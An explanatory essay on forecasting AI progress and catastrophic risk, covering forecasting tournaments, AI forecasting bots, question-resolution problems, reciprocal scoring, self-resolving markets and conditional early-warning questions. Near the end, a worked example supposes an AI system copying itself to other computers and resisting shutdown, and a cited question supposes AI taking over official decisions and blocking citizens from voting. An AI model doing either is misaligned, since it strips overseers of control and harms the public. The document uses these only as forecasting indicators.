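Organisers can also show people what their answers imply. If someone gives a 1% chance of a catastrophe from any pandemic and 0.8% from a natural one, they are attributing about four-fifths of the risk to natural pandemics. They may want to revise one of the numbers once they see this. Asking the same person for a percentage and for odds at different times would provide a similar check.

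A forecaster can also divide an unprecedented event into steps. Suppose a disaster requires three things to go wrong, and each has a 10% chance on its own. Multiplying these probabilities gives 0.1%. But if all three depend on AI advancing unusually fast, the first failure makes the others more likely. If each later step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the combined probability is 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.50, or 2.5%, 25 times as high. Organisers who use this method should therefore ask for the probability of each step assuming the previous ones have occurred.

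## Does a good contest record show whom to trust about advanced AI?

People who do well in contests on elections, wars and prices usually stay above average on similar questions. There is much less evidence that their skill extends to AI progress, and almost none that it extends to the distant future, so a good contest record gives little reason to put extra weight on someone's views about the long-term danger from AI.

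### Do good general forecasters do well on AI?

Superforecasters earn their title mostly on ordinary questions. In the XPT, domain experts gave the four AI outcomes that occurred probabilities 2.2 to 3.7 times as high as the superforecasters did, though the two groups were about equally accurate overall. If the four outcomes were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, strong evidence for the experts' view of AI progress. But if a single surprise about language models caused all four, the evidence is closer to that from one question, a ratio of about 2.8.

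The gap may come more from method than from skill. Superforecasters typically start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust it slightly for whatever is unusual about the present. This worked better than the experts' approach on climate technology. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median superforecaster predicted machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The result was 0.01 million, so both forecasts were far too high, but the experts' was further off.

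Base rates can also keep forecasters from overreacting to news. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders shifted towards betting that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. According to Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and were right. Good Judgment sells these forecasts and chose the example, but people do overreact to AI news too. After OpenAI announced o3, the AI Digest respondents' median forecast for FrontierMath went from too low to too high.

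Specialists may know about trends that don't have a long history, such as scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers use more computing power and data. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten, November 2026), Alexander suggests that reasoning from a big idea, which usually does worse than adjusting a base rate, may do better for AI. He reports that even in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year.

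Some experts think the underestimates of AI progress from 2022 to 2026 need no special explanation. Even well-calibrated forecasters get some questions wrong, and because AI capabilities are correlated, these underestimates may amount to a single error. This is a fairly good defence of the XPT participants, who made all their forecasts within a few months. It is weaker for people who forecast every year, because they could learn from each surprise before making the next forecast. If progress is equally likely to fall above or below a fresh median forecast each year, it should exceed the median five years in a row only about 3% of the time. The record is less one-sided than that, since the AI Digest respondents came close on several benchmarks for 2025.

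### Experts, superforecasters and company leaders

Todd found that AI experts had underestimated progress less than superforecasters and the public had. He also judged that the leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic over the 18 months up to October 2026. He thinks that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

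A delay by the same factor matters more over longer periods, since a two-year prediction could take six years to come true. Company leaders also have a financial interest in seeming optimistic, and their public statements often lack probabilities or precise criteria, which makes the statements hard to compare fairly with a survey panel's forecasts.

Todd's ranking also comes from a period of fast progress, and the order isn't the same on every question. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting systems, compares them with a score that superforecasters set in 2024. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a LEAP survey from February 2026 in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat that score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. By July 2026, several AI systems had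 roughly matched it. All three groups' dates were therefore probably too late, but this time the superforecasters were closest.

For questions about the next year or two of AI progress, the evidence moderately favours people who follow the field closely. That evidence covers only a few years and a few linked questions, so superforecasters' doubts still deserve attention, especially about how quickly the rest of the economy will adopt a technology.

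### Does short-run accuracy favour any view of the long run?

Experts and superforecasters disagree far more about catastrophe than about benchmark scores. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI. The concerned group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Debate doesn't seem to close such gaps. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion in the XPT moved neither side much, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

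Short-run accuracy could help readers choose between these views if the more accurate forecasters tended to agree about the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute checked this after 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved. It divided participants into four groups, from least to most accurate, and compared the groups' median estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

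This null result rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one. If the analysis included all 169 participants, the margin of error on a correlation near zero would be about ±0.15. Luck in the accuracy scores also makes any real correlation look smaller:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the accuracy scores)

Reliability is the correlation that would appear between two such sets of scores for the same people. Suppose it was 0.4, similar to what researchers have found in other tournaments. A true correlation of 0.24 would then be measured as 0.15, at the edge of the margin of error. Even a correlation of 0.24 would explain only about 6% of the variation in people's risk estimates, so accuracy would still be a poor guide to who is right.

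The mixture of subjects may have hidden a relationship specific to AI. Someone who expected every technology to advance quickly would have gained on the AI questions and lost on the climate ones, and the overall score would not show either. The result also doesn't show that experts and superforecasters are equally credible about catastrophe, because one group may be right for reasons that these questions didn't test.

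More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that there is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system as capable as people across most kinds of intellectual work. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If it happens, the experts will have given the outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did, but if it doesn't, the superforecasters will have only a small advantage, at 99% against 91%.

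Respondents to the AI Digest survey all follow AI. On its benchmark questions, those who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 did about as well as those who expected this later. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives average scores of −0.014 for the first group and +0.059 for the second. Higher scores are better, and individual scores ranged from about −6 to 2.

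About four-fifths of the second group, the people with "long" timelines, still expected such machines in the 2030s, since half of all respondents expected them by 2030 and 90% by 2040. The survey therefore can't show how people who expect them in the 22nd century would have scored.

People can also agree about next year's benchmark scores and disagree about later progress. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that very advanced AI is decades away. They disagree crucially about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards machines that can do every job. Two people with these views could make identical benchmark forecasts and tie in a contest, which would leave their main disagreement untested.

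### How good are AI forecasters?

Some AI systems now match top human forecasters on ordinary questions. They are also much cheaper than a team of superforecasters, so many people will want to ask them about the future of AI.

ForecastBench has "dataset questions", which software generates from sources such as share prices and economic statistics, and "market questions", which come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also ranked above the median superforecaster forecast on market questions, which no AI system had done before. A test for a difference in overall accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave p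 = 0.41. That doesn't prove they are equally good, and the institute noted that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants in the Metaculus Cup. Metaculus' forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

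But a cup has only about fifty questions, and luck matters a lot. Midway through the summer cup, only two humans and two AI systems from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a post by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares these placings to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests.

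FutureEval is a better test because the Pros and the bots answer the same questions at about the same time. Wilson gives the score of a team of ten top bots against ten Pros in each season, with zero meaning a tie:

| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant lead for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
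| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | No |

In spring 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.9 to 2.4. On a yes-or-no question where the Pros gave the actual outcome a 70% chance, that range corresponds to bot forecasts of 67% to 72%, so any real gap was probably small. Metaculus chose that season's bot team by its results on questions that the Pros didn't answer, so hindsight didn't inflate the team's score. Individual Pros still have an edge over individual bots, having taken nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer.

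### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment disputes the ForecastBench result. The superforecasters' score comes from July 2024, when 39 of them answered one set of questions. AI systems have improved since then and answer newer questions, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to adjust for differences in question difficulty. Good Judgment also points out that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally work in teams and revise more. In the earlier LEAP survey, one respondent noted that if enough AI systems take the test, one will eventually pass by chance.

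These are reasonable objections to ForecastBench, but most don't apply to FutureEval. The Pros there are current, can see one another's forecasts and can discuss each question. In July 2026, Good Judgment cited Metaculus as evidence that the Pros beat AI systems "by a large margin". That was true in mid-2025, but the results from spring and summer 2026 don't support it.

The choice of questions is a more serious problem. Good Judgment complains that even the market questions include some that people can answer from a sports database or climate records, such as whether Messi will score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo. Its clients ask about new geopolitical situations with little data, and questions about advanced AI are often more like those than like sports questions.

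Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices that ForecastBench shows them. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tested 527 ForecastBench entries and found that 442 did significantly worse than the market. After a correction for the number of tests, none did significantly better.

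Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to clearly beating the market. Their average Brier scores were better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017 respectively, but the evidence that either beats it is weak. The superforecasters saw the market prices too, and some mentioned them in their explanations, so copying the prices doesn't explain why Cassi's system does as well as the superforecasters.

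A forecaster's score on questions with a market price may overstate how well it would do on the many long-run questions about AI that have no active market. ForecastBench runs its own basic models with and without market prices, and scores them on an index where answering 50% every time scores 50. Dominus found that these models typically scored 51.5 without prices and 68.1 with them, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. There is no such comparison for Cassi's system, which may depend on prices much less.

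### Where AI forecasters' success may weaken

The method behind AI forecasters' success could also lead them to underestimate AI progress. Telling the Future describes their main advantage as being able to do a week of human research in half an hour and to ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates. The standard prompt for Metaculus' own bots includes a reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. This is good advice on most questions, but it would have made forecasts less accurate on many AI questions since 2021.

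Telling an AI forecaster to expect faster AI progress apparently doesn't help. When Alexander asked staff at the Forecasting Research Institute about this, they told him that the forecaster gives higher numbers on every AI question without really working out what faster progress would imply.

Even forecasts on other subjects can depend on AI progress. Alexander asked two AI systems for the probability that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Their answers were 7% and 8.8%, close to a human superforecaster's 5 to 10%. But the first system's explanation included the claim that success would be very hard "without transformative AI acceleration". If AI greatly speeds up medical research, all three forecasts could be too low.

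Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a major AI accident if governments pass a safety law. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions but expected it to improve gradually. They expected results from a new test within a few months.

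A perfect conditional forecast can still mislead a policymaker who wants to know what a law would cause. Suppose half of all possible futures are dangerous and half are safe. Governments pass the law in 80% of the dangerous futures and 20% of the safe ones. The law halves the chance of an accident, from 20% to 10% in a dangerous future and from 2% to 1% in a safe one. The conditional forecasts are then

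chance of an accident with the law = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

chance of an accident without the law = 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%

Governments mostly act when there is danger, so accidents are more common in futures with the law, even though the law always reduces the risk. Asking about dangerous and safe futures separately would show the law's real effect. Forecasters may need to separate many such factors, and ten yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations. People would find forecasting all of them unbearable, but an AI system could do it at a modest cost. At least one company is trying something similar, though Alexander knows of no study of how well it works.

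Nobody can rerun history to check a causal forecast, so the Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times to see how the outcomes differ. The game is far simpler than the real world, but it may show how much accuracy AI systems lose when they move from ordinary forecasts to conditional and causal ones.

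Long-range forecasts are the hardest to test. FutureEval's questions resolve within months, and the Metaculus Cup lasts about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he thinks human judgement still has an advantage over AI in forecasting years ahead, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to check.

Researchers could avoid the wait by giving an AI system only information from before a past date and asking it to predict what came next. This works only if no information about later events leaks in, and *AI Forecasting in 2026* cites leakage as its reason for doubting earlier claims of superforecaster-level accuracy. Leaks may be especially hard to prevent in questions about AI progress, since a recent model's own abilities are evidence of how fast AI advanced.

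## What if a question resolves badly, or too late?

A forecast's score is reliable only if the question was resolved correctly. AI questions can resolve badly even when they specify a date and a number, because companies and benchmark designers keep changing the things that forecasters are asked about. Other questions will resolve decades too late to be useful, and a correct forecast that AI would cause human extinction could never be scored because nobody would be left to do it.

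### Questions that changed after people had answered

The AI Digest survey for 2025 asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its models' persuasive abilities from medium to high. The median respondent gave this a 40% chance. In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of risk categories, so the question had no answer and nobody received a score for it. The question was precise, but it depended on a document that OpenAI could rewrite.

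Gemini 3 Pro's RE-Bench score of 1.13 covered only five of the seven tasks. Its overall score would have been 0.98 if it had averaged 0.6 on the other two, or 1.24 if it had averaged 1.5. The median forecast of 1.1 could therefore have been too high or too low.

Benchmarks can also have a ceiling that forecasters overlook. The highest possible scores on RE-Bench's seven tasks range from about 1.25 to 2.53, so the highest possible average is 1.82. Some respondents forecast a higher average, probably because they hadn't considered the limit. Dropping two tasks moves the ceiling to between 1.54 and 2.03, depending on which two. On SWE-bench Verified, 5 to 10% of the problems are probably faulty, and all the models that Epoch AI had run on it had together solved only 87%. The median forecast for the best single model was 88%.

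OSWorld, a test of computer use, changed while forecasters were waiting for the result. An update in July altered most of its tasks, later updates changed a tenth of the instructions, and another tenth of the tasks use live data from the web. Epoch AI also revised the best score from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. A forecast of 60% would have been closer to the original score than a forecast of 75%, but further from the revised score.

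The revenue question gave respondents an outdated starting figure, and its wording may also have confused them. It asked for annualised revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. If the companies' annualised revenue grew at a steady rate from $6.4 billion to $30.4 billion, they took in about $15 billion over the whole year, close to the median forecast of $16 billion. Respondents who thought the question asked for the full-year total could therefore have forecast that total almost correctly. Epoch AI doubts that this explains the error, because the survey's background figures were annualised. Of the 33 respondents who explained their forecasts, nine clearly meant annualised revenue, two clearly meant the full-year total, and 22 were unclear.

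### Three rulings and seven winners

Ordinary questions cause disputes too. After Alexander had emailed the winners of the 2022 ACX contest, an entrant pointed out problems with the rulings. Astral Codex Ten describes three doubtful cases. Nancy Pelosi had said she would step down as the Democrats' leader in the House, but not that she would leave Congress, so it was unclear whether she had announced plans to retire. The Biden administration had planned a "social cost of carbon" above $100 but hadn't adopted it. The organisers had ruled that no cabinet-level official had resigned, but Eric Lander, a science adviser who did resign, technically held that rank.

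The corrections changed who finished third, fourth and fifth, but not first or second. Alexander rewarded the top five under both sets of rulings, seven people in all. A few very confident entrants moved by dozens of places. Correcting the ruling on resignations, for example, would have lowered the log score of a 2% forecast from −0.02 to −3.91.

These three rulings were largely unrelated, which limited the damage. In an AI contest, a single decision, such as whether to accept companies' own test results, could push many answers in the same direction. Organisers can reduce this risk by naming the evaluator, the benchmark version and a backup source in advance, and by stating when they will cancel a question. If a ruling is still doubtful, they can publish the ranking under each interpretation.

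### Who decides whether progress was rapid?

Questions about "AGI" have a different problem, because people don't agree on what would count. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between AI that is able to do most valuable work, AI that businesses have put to that use, and AI that has transformed society. These could happen many years apart. Between two AI Impacts surveys, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Even for a single definition, how a survey frames the question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. A better definition wouldn't end the disagreement, since people with similar training who use the same definition and data still reach very different conclusions.

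Organisers can instead let someone judge the outcome. The XPT asked whether Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and LEAP used a panel. LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. Participants predicted what percentage of LEAP's panelists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the best match for what had happened.

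On average, the experts predicted that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and 28% would choose "slow". The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these figures as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves. A critic objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (November 2025) that nobody can infer the probability a person assigns to a scenario from their prediction of a vote.

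Suppose two experts both think that 80% of the panel would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. One gives rapid progress a 5% chance but thinks 20% of the panel would choose it even if it didn't happen. The other gives it a 25% chance and thinks only 4% would choose it wrongly. They expect the same vote:

0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%

0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4% = 23%

The institute corrected its report but defended the question, arguing that it can count votes in 2030 and reward accurate predictions of them, whereas people may still disagree then about whether progress was rapid. That is a good reason to ask about the vote, but it doesn't justify leaving out other questions. The correction also couldn't change the answers forecasters had already given. At least one superforecaster said he had misread the question and given his own probability of the scenario, and others may have done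 the same. Organisers could avoid this by asking forecasters for their own probability of each scenario as well as their prediction of the vote, and for the vote they expect if each scenario comes true.

### Paying people to predict other forecasters

LEAP's panel won't vote until the end of 2030, and a question about 2100 would take far longer. Reciprocal scoring removes the wait by scoring people against other forecasters instead of the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose roughly this procedure:

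1. Organisers recruit people with strong forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate with each other.
2. Both groups answer the same questions. Members can share research and argue within their own group.
3. The organisers calculate the median forecast of each group.
4. They pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median.

If a forecaster believes the other group is skilled and trying to find the truth, her best guess at its median forecast is her own best estimate of the truth. Organisers can pay her as soon as both groups have finished forecasting.

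The method doesn't always produce careful forecasts. Karger and colleagues imagine three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, who win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Nobody gains by changing their answer alone, whichever number they settle on. The careful answer becomes the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one of them always works hard, the prize is worth the effort, and they all expect careful research to lead to the same number.

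Forecasters also have a reason to ignore anything they think the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues recommend large groups to reduce this problem. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But members of a group often read the same sources, and anyone who finds the article still has to persuade enough colleagues to move the median.

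Friends in opposite groups could also agree on their answers in advance. Organisers can make this harder by keeping membership anonymous and using more than two groups.

### Does it make people accurate?

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in June 2021 on ten questions that would resolve by the end of that month, on subjects such as Covid cases, oil prices, the temperature in New York and the number of earthquakes. After exclusions, the study had 1,284 participants, recruited online and randomly assigned to Brier scoring, reciprocal scoring or no scoring. Under reciprocal scoring, people tried to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The five best performers in each scored group won $100, while the researchers drew five winners at random from the unscored group.

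The table gives the median errors on a standardised scale, where lower is better. One measure uses only people's median forecasts, and the other uses the five percentiles they gave for each quantity:

| Group | Error of median forecasts | Error across five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring (433 people) | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring (428) | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring (423) | −0.53 | −0.61 |
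| Superforecasters (17) | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did about as well as Brier scoring (p = 0.40) and clearly better than no scoring. On the other measure, it did slightly worse than Brier scoring, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The margin of error on the difference between the two methods is about ±0.14, which is large compared with the 0.19 by which Brier scoring improved on no scoring on the main measure. The experiment therefore shows that reciprocal scoring helps, but not that it helps as much as scoring people against the truth.

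The questions were also about the next few weeks, and participants had links to historical data. On such questions, people predicting a superforecaster's forecast will usually look up the same figures as people predicting the outcome. This may not hold for questions about AI in 2100, where there is much less to look up.

A second study used the method on questions that nobody can resolve. In August 2020, two teams of skilled forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020 and 2021, first as things stood and then if the government immediately introduced various policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams worked separately but ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for the policies' estimated effects on deaths in 2020.

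Their forecasts without any new policy could be checked, and they were much too low. The combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020, when just under 379,000 people died. The forecast for all of 2021 was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by 29 September. The study had no comparison group, so people scored in the ordinary way might have made the same mistake. It does show that two independent teams can agree closely about policies while both badly underestimating the death toll.

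In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said they sometimes hadn't, and estimated an average gap of 15% between their beliefs and their forecasts.

### Agreement and truth

A reasonable objection to reciprocal scoring is that it rewards agreement with another group, which is valuable only if that group is likely to be right. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if a tournament has many poor forecasters, the good ones will predict poor answers and everyone will converge on them. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, also wouldn't have been too impressed if the Covid teams had matched the best published study of the policies, because they could have found that study and copied it.

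Reciprocal scoring could discourage AI forecasters from reporting information that a panel lacks. For example, the LEAP experts' FrontierMath forecast for 2027 was far too low. If LEAP had paid people for matching it, someone who expected 90% but knew the panel's views would have earned the most by saying 55%.

The choice of panel could also determine the answer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project on AI risk, people paid to match the sceptics would have moved towards 0.12%, and people paid to match the concerned group would have moved towards 20%. One alternative is to ask forecasters to predict each group's answer separately. This tests whether they understand both sides, but it can't show which side is right.

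Reciprocal scoring is therefore better suited to encouraging effort than to settling a deep disagreement. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend using such methods to supplement ordinary accuracy scores, which organisers can still collect on questions that resolve within a few years.

### Markets without an outcome

Prediction markets have a similar problem with distant events, since few people want to lock up money until 2100. If a contract costs 50 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 52, she might wait decades for a 4% profit. Alexander discusses a chain of shorter markets. Today's traders bet on the price in five years, traders at that point bet on the price five years later, and so on until the outcome is known. Betting on ranges of future prices could turn a small disagreement into a worthwhile profit. But the chain needs a real outcome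 at the end, so it can't properly price human extinction, because nobody could collect the winnings.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a market that needs no outcome at all. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The final forecast then stands in for the truth, and earlier forecasters earn money for moving the market towards it:

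payment = r × ln(q / previous q) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − previous q))

In this formula, q is the person's forecast and r is the market's final forecast. Someone who raises the forecast from 20% to 30% earns 0.082 if the market closes at 40% and loses 0.080 if it closes at 10%.

The last few forecasters before the close receive a flat fee instead. Without this rule, someone near the end could gain by misleading the final forecaster, who would have seen little other new information. They would be tempted to exaggerate, because confident agreement pays better than uncertain agreement. Two people who both say 90% score −0.33 before the comparison with the previous forecast, while two who both say 50% score −0.69. If enough people with new information come between a forecaster and the close, her influence on the final forecast becomes too small for her to gain by lying. Nobody knows in advance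 when the market will close. If it had a 2% chance of closing after each forecast, 50 people would take part on average, and if the last ten received the flat fee, about 40 would be paid for accuracy.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that honesty is an equilibrium in this market, so nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof relies on five assumptions:

- Everyone is perfectly rational and neutral about risk, and everyone knows this.
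- They all start with the same beliefs, and know that too.
- Different evidence always leads to different forecasts, so that later forecasters can work out what earlier ones knew.
- Once the true answer is fixed, each person's evidence is independent of everyone else's.
- Everyone's evidence is at least slightly informative, and nobody's is overwhelming.

Several of these assumptions look doubtful for advanced AI. Forecasters mostly see the same benchmark results and company announcements, so their evidence isn't independent. They also start with different beliefs, and eight weeks of reading and discussion in the project on AI risk barely brought the two groups closer. If such people traded in turn, the final forecast might depend mostly on who traded last. Averaging several late forecasts would reduce that dependence, but it wouldn't correct a mistake that all of them shared.

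The market also has an equilibrium in which everyone repeats the same number and is paid nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues think the most important next step is to test the market on real people.

An ordinary market that pays out at its own final price would be riskier. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble, because the contracts have no value apart from what traders expect others to pay. It describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took far longer than planned, so the organisers paid traders at the final prices. The market correctly predicted 75% of the results, but this isn't evidence for the payment method, since traders had expected the real results to determine their winnings.

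### Nearer signs of a distant event

Another approach is to find an earlier event that would change forecasts of the distant one. Forecasters estimate the probability of the earlier event, then the probability of the distant event if the earlier one happens and if it doesn't. The earlier event has to provide information about the distant one, but it doesn't have to cause it.

Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She thinks there is a 20% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself to other computers and resist being shut down. If that happens, she would raise her estimate to 13%, and if it doesn't, she would lower it to 3%. These numbers are consistent, because they average back to where she started:

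0.20 × 13% + 0.80 × 3% = 2.6% + 2.4% = 5%

If she had said her estimate would rise to 13% or stay at 5%, the average would be 6.6%, and she would need to change at least one of her answers.

One way to measure how much the early event would tell her is the average squared change in her forecast:

0.20 × (0.13 − 0.05)² + 0.80 × (0.03 − 0.05)² = 0.0016

This is also how much she expects her Brier score on the long-run question to improve once she knows about the early event. Learning the long-run answer itself would improve her expected score by 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475, so the early event provides about 3.4% of the maximum improvement. A more dramatic event can be much less useful if it is unlikely. An event that would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening provides about 0.4% of the maximum.

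In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this idea to write better questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their minds about human extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much the answer to each question would change their minds. One of the most informative questions was whether AI systems would, by 2030, take over official decisions in some harmful way, for example by preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. On the researchers' own version of the percentage, this question provided 3.55% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best of ten popular questions from forecasting platforms.

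Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). This result is promising, but it rests on quick judgements by eight people, most of whom thought the risk was low. The process was also very laborious. McCaslin and colleagues suggest using language models to reduce the work, though AI systems have so far done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public try the format. It includes the question about 2100, four early signs, and a pair of conditional questions for each sign.

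Even good early indicators may not resolve much of the disagreement about AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics and the concerned group searched for questions whose answers would bring them closer together by 2030. One of the best was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. The sceptics mostly wanted to see demonstrations of lethal technology or of AI systems seeking power, while the concerned group cared more about progress in making AI systems safe. Neither group would have learned much about the long-run risk from near-term economic effects or many measures of AI capability, which contests often ask about.

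Conditional forecasts can also guide decisions before the disagreement is resolved. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments choose specific events that would make them revise their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research.

Only part of a conditional forecast can be scored on time. In the example above, researchers will know in 2030 whether the 20% forecast was reasonable, but not whether 13% and 3% were the right estimates for 2100. They can at least check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would. Someone who said they would move from 5% to 13% but stays at 5% has either learned something else in the meantime or misjudged what would persuade them.
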